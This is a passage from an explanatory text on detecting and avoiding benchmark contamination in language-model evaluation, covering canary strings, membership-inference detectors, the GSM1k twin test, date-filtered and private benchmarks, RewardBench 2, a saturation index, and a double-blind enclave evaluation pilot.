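A 13-gram search misses a copied passage if one word in every dozen has been changed. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that tolerates substituted, inserted and deleted words. It lists 36 benchmark items that only this tolerant search flagged, with the results of manual checks. In one, the texts differed by a missing "in". Word matching fails completely on translated text. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* also ran its check in English once its training data included the English originals. Comparing vectors that represent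 meaning, as in the study of soft contamination, can find rewordings that share few words with the original.

Some test makers add a canary string, a long random code, to every file of a test. Developers can filter out documents that contain it, and if a model can recite the code, some document with the code was in its training data. According to a blog post on tianpan.co (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an early version of GPT-4 could recite the code of the BIG-bench benchmark. However, a model could have learned the code from a page that discusses it rather than from the test itself, and a model that can't recite the code may still have trained on copies of the items without it. Paraphrases like those of GPQA don't normally contain the canary string.

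### Testing the model instead

Most developers of large models don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. One method applies the rank argument used for thresholds to the order of a test's items. If that order is arbitrary and the model wasn't trained on the test file, there is only a 1% chance that the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of 99 random shuffles. The method gives a valid p-value without reference data, but it detects a file only if the model was trained on it in its published order.

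Other tests use the probability that a model gives to each item. Training on a text makes it more probable, but some texts are easy to predict anyway, so the evidence from any one item is weak and the tester has to average over many. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) measures the strength of such a score by its efficacy e, the difference between its averages on trained-on and unseen items, divided by its standard deviation on unseen items. If a share a of m test items is in the training data, the average score moves by a·e standard deviations, and the standard error of the average is 1/√m of a standard deviation. The signal is therefore about

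a · e · √m

standard errors. With a fifth of the items in the training data and an efficacy of 0.5, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 620 items for an 80% chance of detecting it. If only a twentieth of the items are there, it needs about 9,900, more than most benchmarks have.

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three published methods for detecting whether a model trained on a given dataset, using 25 models. In the 335 cases with a known answer, the detectors were right 201 times (60%). The model had not trained on the data in at least 184 of those cases, so always answering "not trained" would have been right at least 55% of the time.

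LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect items with a reference set known to be absent from the model's training data. It combines several probability-based scores and uses a statistical test to decide whether the suspect items score more like training data than the reference items do. When both sets came from the same large collection of text, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. On OLMo 2, it was right in 12 of 18 cases, while answering "not trained" every time would have been right in 15. OLMo 2 was trained on the training split of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on MMLU or the reading test DROP. With each benchmark's test split as the reference, the method flagged the training splits of all three. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that it wrongly flagged MMLU and DROP because their training and test splits differ in style or difficulty.

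Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a small language model to generate a reference set instead of requiring an existing one. It then tests whether adding the audited model's probabilities makes it easier to distinguish real text from synthetic text than using the wording alone. With 2,000 documents per dataset, the synthetic text was so unlike the real text that the wording was enough to distinguish them, and the method was right in 12 of 32 cases. It was right in 23 of 32 when the generator was trained on nearly the full datasets, which is more text than any ordinary benchmark has.

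CoDeC puts another item from the same dataset in front of each test item. This usually makes an unfamiliar item easier to predict, but helps less or even hurts if the model has learned the dataset. The contamination score is the share of items that become harder to predict. In the 32 cases where LLM Dataset Inference did well, CoDeC flagged every split, whether or not the model had trained on it, and so was right in exactly half. It can separate familiar kinds of text from unfamiliar ones, but can't identify which split of a dataset a model trained on.

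Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, so careful tuning might improve their results. Later training can make detection even harder. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that several detectors had average AUCs between about 0.50 and 0.57, barely better than guessing, on models fine-tuned on test items and then trained with reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that more reinforcement learning makes the contamination harder to detect.

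A negative result from a behavioural detector is weak evidence that a test was absent from the training data, and a positive result may reflect a difference between the datasets being compared. Recitation of the kind OpenAI found, when it occurs, is much stronger evidence that a model trained on the test. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that detectors can't yet replace a public record of what a model trained on.

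The developer in the running example can search the six fine-tuning datasets for exact and reworded copies of requests from the two further datasets, which shows whether fine-tuning included any of them. The developer can also choose a base model with public pretraining data and search that. Another check is to reword 200 requests from the two further datasets without changing their meaning, and run the frozen classifier on both versions. If the classifier gets only one version right in a tenth of the pairs, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A drop of 10 points would then show that the classifier depends on the original wording, either because it memorised the requests or because it learned how people in those datasets phrase them.

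## New, private and double-blind test sets

Because contamination is hard to detect afterwards, some evaluators test models on items they can't have trained on. Evaluators can write new items, use items published after the model's training data ends, or keep items secret. A lower score on such items may mean that the model had memorised the old ones, or that the new ones are harder.

### A twin of an old test

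GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By June 2024, the top models scored over 95% on it. To find out how much of such scores came from memorization, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write a matching set, GSM1k, without help from any language model (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

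Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one that needed about the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 also passed a final audit. From these, the team chose 1,205 whose answers were about as large as GSM8k's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

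The worst models scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families did too, to a lesser extent. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of its problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many parameters.

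A small drop doesn't show that a model never saw the old test. Suppose a model can solve a share p of new problems and has memorised the answers to a share m of the old ones, whether or not it could have solved them. Its accuracy on the old test is p + m(1 − p), so the gap between the tests is

m(1 − p)

A model that has memorised half the old answers will score 25 points higher on the old test than on a new one if it can solve 50% of the problems without memorisation, but only 2.5 points higher if it can solve 95%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models have small gaps either because their developers were more careful about contamination or because the models can solve new problems even if they have memorised some old ones. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company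 cleaned the data for that model alone.

Sampling noise also limits what one model's gap can show. GSM8k's test split has 1,319 problems, so for a model with 70% accuracy on both tests, the gap has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Noise is very unlikely to explain an 8-point drop, but it could explain a 3-point drop. Consistent drops across a family of models are better evidence than one small drop.

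### Memorisation or harder problems

The same drops would appear if GSM1k were harder than GSM8k, so the researchers compared the difficulty of the two tests in several ways. In one comparison, they showed people five problems, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and paid them for finding the odd one out. Participants succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The difference is 1.6 standard errors, so the new problems look much like the old ones.

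They also gave 14 people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as possible. On average, people solved 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, which suggests that the new problems are, if anything, slightly easier. But if the two averages are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 0.39 problems, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in difficulty. It also measured speed under pressure more than accuracy.

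A third check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on data from before GSM8k existed. Neither did noticeably better on one test than on the other. In principle, such models are the ideal control, because any gap between their scores must come from the problems themselves. But models this old solve so few problems on either test that a difference in difficulty would hardly show.

The best evidence on whether GSM1k is much harder than GSM8k comes from comparing newer models. If it were, all models of similar ability should lose accuracy. But some Claude models scored slightly higher on GSM1k than on GSM8k, while other models with similar GSM8k scores did clearly worse on GSM1k. In the ImageNet re-test, by contrast, every model's accuracy fell by a similar amount, which suggested that the new images were harder.

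If memory caused the drops, the models with the largest drops should also find GSM8k's text unusually probable. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.36 between the size of the drop and the average log probability per character that a model gave to the GSM8k test. That is a real but loose relationship, and the exceptions are informative:

- The Llemma models gave the test text a high probability but showed almost no drop. Their developers had found a very small number of GSM8k examples in the training data.
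- Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but gave the text a fairly low probability. It had learned from a reward model that scored individual steps of solutions, and the researchers suspect that information about the correct steps leaked through those scores.
- Two versions of Mixtral-8x22b had the highest and the lowest probability of all the models, yet similar drops.

Contamination is therefore probably not the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that some developers collected training data resembling the benchmark or chose checkpoints by their GSM8k scores. Choosing checkpoints this way is ordinary selection bias, and it would make a model score lower on a twin test set than on GSM8k even if no test problem had entered the training data.

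A new test that copies the style of an old one can't show whether a model has learned to solve only problems in that style. If a developer trains a model on thousands of problems written like GSM8k's, the model's scores rise on both GSM8k and the new test.

An easier way to make twins is to turn each problem into a program that fills in new numbers, and to use each set of numbers only once. Zhang and colleagues point out that this method covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. A model that has memorised the steps of a solution could apply them to the new numbers, so a high score on such a twin is weaker evidence than a high score on newly written problems.

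### Tests dated after the training data

A test item written after a model's training data was collected can't be in that data. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, records when each of its competition problems was published, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems published after its training cutoff. This takes less work than writing a twin of an existing test set because the competitions supply the problems.

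Whether a test set is new to a model depends on when the model's last training stage ended. A developer may report when the pretraining text was collected, but fine-tuning data is often newer. An item can also be older than it looks, for example if competition organizers reuse a textbook problem. A model with web access can look up published answers during the test, whatever the date of its training data.

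A fall in accuracy after a model's training cut-off date could again mean that the problems became harder, rather than that the model had seen the earlier ones in training. Comparing models with different cut-off dates helps to separate the two causes. For example, an evaluator could test two such models on problems from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Training data ends | Accuracy on 2024 problems | Accuracy on 2025 problems | Change |
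|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | December 2024 | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| B | December 2025 | 80% | 78% | −2 points |

Model B could have trained on both years' problems, so its 2-point fall suggests that the 2025 problems are slightly harder. Model A could have trained only on the 2024 problems. Subtracting B's fall from A's 10-point fall leaves 8 points, which is an estimate of how much A gained from training on them. The estimate assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores equally and that B gains equally from training on each year's problems. The second assumption is doubtful because newer problems have had less time to spread across the web.

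Dated tests are often small as well. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a popular source of new problems, has only 30 a year, which gives a standard error of 7.3 points for a model with 80% accuracy. New problems are also needed each year, since this year's are no longer new for next year's models.

### Unpublished prompts in RewardBench 2

*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the same group's successor to RewardBench, the test of reward models that overlapped with the Skywork preference data. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. The group also checked the prompts against 20 widely used evaluations and found no overlap. Most earlier tests of reward models had borrowed prompts from the same benchmarks that developers use to evaluate chatbots.

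Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. The format also changed, so the drop doesn't measure how much contamination had raised the old scores. In the first RewardBench, the model picks the better of two responses, so guessing gives 50%. In most of RewardBench 2, it picks the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%.

The change of format alone can lower a score considerably. Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of pairs. If it knows the answer 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, its accuracy with four responses is

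0.8 + 0.2/4 = 85%

If instead it has a separate 90% chance of ranking the good response above each of the three bad ones, its accuracy is

0.9³ ≈ 73%

The format could therefore account for a drop of about 5 to 17 points in these two cases, even without contamination.

The subjects are also harder, as the scores of one leading reward model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, show.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of prompts | Score |
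|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (avoiding off-topic answers) | 495 | Unpublished conversations | 95.4% |
| Factuality | 475 | Unpublished conversations | 78.5% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Unpublished conversations | 69.9% |
| Precise instructions, such as avoiding a letter | 160 | Unpublished conversations | 37.2% |
| Safety | 450 | An existing dataset, CoCoNot | 95.8% |
| Ties (questions with several right answers) | 102 | Written for the test | 83.2% |

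The first four domains all use unpublished prompts, but the scores range from 37.2% to 95.4%. New prompts alone don't make the model fail. Most of the variation must come from what the model has to judge in each domain.

There is some evidence of overfitting to the first RewardBench. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models without tuning them to the new version, and these models' scores on the two versions agreed more closely than those of other developers' models. They consider this a possible sign that other developers had optimised for the first version. But other developers' models also differ from one another in more ways, which could also weaken the agreement.

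The Skywork models trained on the first release of the preference data scored 75.8% and 73.1% on RewardBench 2, and their counterparts trained on the cleaned release scored 75.3% and 71.7%. Each score has a standard error of roughly 1.1 points, so there is no sign that cleaning the data changed how well the models judge new prompts. Comparing the same pairs of models on the first RewardBench would show how much the overlap had inflated the old scores.

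RewardBench 2 is now public, so developers of newer reward models may have trained on it. Its safety prompts were not new even when it was released.

### Who holds a private test

Keeping a test secret avoids this problem only if no model developer can see it. FrontierMath, a set of about 300 difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was unpublished when OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, with solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not have.

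A developer who has agreed not to train on a test but has access to its problems can still use them to compare versions of a model, or to find weak areas and collect training data for those areas. Withholding the solutions makes this much harder, but a holdout of 50 problems can reveal only a large difference in scores. If a model solves a quarter of the problems, the gap between its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the gap would have to exceed about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

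Running a private test can expose its questions. To test proprietary models, Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to the developers. They thought it unlikely that the companies would train on it, but kept back a few extra problems in case they did. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest.

A company can promise not to store an evaluator's prompts, but the evaluator cannot check. The company could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but these are among its most valuable property. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), no outside evaluator is known to have received a leading company's weights just to protect a benchmark. Evaluators can avoid this problem with open-weight models by downloading them and running them privately.

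### Whether private benchmarks last longer

In the ICML paper *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. Keeping a test private may therefore not keep it useful for longer, and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

They define a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top models and their scores are close to the highest level observed. Their index uses the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of test items n:

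S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/√([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/√n)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the two scores is small compared with the uncertainty. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

The formula divides by √n where the usual standard error would have n. Akhtar and colleagues chose this so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results, but it makes the uncertainty look much larger than sampling alone would. For a benchmark with 1,000 items where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is 0.75, which counts as highly saturated. With n in place of √n, the index is about 0.0001, the lowest category. When the researchers made this change for all 60 benchmarks, the order changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

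The finding about private tests is based on four benchmarks, compared with 56 public ones. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. So the study can't rule out a large benefit or a large disadvantage from secrecy. It also uses a snapshot of each leaderboard, which shows how saturated benchmarks of different ages are but not how fast any of them became saturated.

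Age and size mattered more consistently in the researchers' regression, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. The effect of age was modest. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five, and the trend was not statistically significant. The link with size is partly built into the index, which gives the same gap between models more weight when the benchmark is larger.

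None of this measures contamination. A private test can prevent contamination and still saturate because models have learned to do the task. The high scores are then deserved, but the test is no longer useful for ranking models. A contaminated public test can remain unsaturated if one developer's model has memorised it and scores far above the rest.

### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way to test a company's model without either side revealing its secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that testing previously meant exposing either the prompts or the weights. In the pilot, both went into a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the company running the machine can't read it.

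The chip also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a digital fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compare the fingerprint with the software they expect. Trask and colleagues set out seven steps:

1. The model's owner prepares its weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the code that scores the responses.
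2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, they exchange a mock model or a mock benchmark to develop against.
5. Each party uploads its code and its confidential files to the enclave.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, but the software verifies that these call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.
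7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

The sixth step is needed because a fingerprint shows only that the software hasn't changed. An accurate fingerprint of the owner's hidden code would not stop that code from copying the prompts to an outside server.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, on two sets of prompts. AVERI, an independent institute for auditing AI, used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, which cover hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined,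 the nonprofit that makes the PySyft software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

The technical report gives no safety scores, so the pilot demonstrates the procedure but adds nothing to what is known about the model. It also gives no price. It puts the extra computing at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 article by the chip maker Nvidia, not from a measurement in the pilot. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor. Trask and colleagues say that the main burden is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

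In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran an earlier trial with GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, both of which were public. The 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides had real secrets to protect, so its weaknesses matter more.

An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that verified the enclave's signature, so AVERI had to trust the company whose model it was testing more than the general design requires. Google also decided that running Gemini using only open-source components was too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confine it to the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Because building the enclave's operating system uses private signing keys, outsiders can't rebuild it exactly or independently confirm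 that the system's fingerprint matches the published source code. The report acknowledges these limits and leaves them to future work.

With those caveats, the pilot protected the prompts better than a promise not to store them would. But the enclave only keeps prompts secret once they enter it, so the evidence that Gemini hadn't already seen the AILuminate prompts comes from their history in the reserve set. The seven steps also don't establish that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. If the evaluator reports a score for each new version, adaptive reuse is still possible even though nobody at the company has read a question.

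The developer in the running example can get much of the same protection without an enclave. After the developer freezes the classifier, a colleague writes 500 new requests in the style of the two further datasets, following their labelling rules, and runs the classifier on them without showing them to the developer. If accuracy is about 85%, the difference in accuracy between 500 old requests and 500 new ones has a standard error of 2.3 points, so a drop of 8 points would be hard to explain by chance.

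To check whether the new requests are harder, the colleague can also run a word-counting classifier trained on the six fine-tuning datasets. It has had no pretraining, so it can't have memorised the two further datasets that way. If it also loses about 8 points, the drop is more likely due to harder requests. If its accuracy holds steady, the main suspected cause is the language model's earlier exposure to the old requests.
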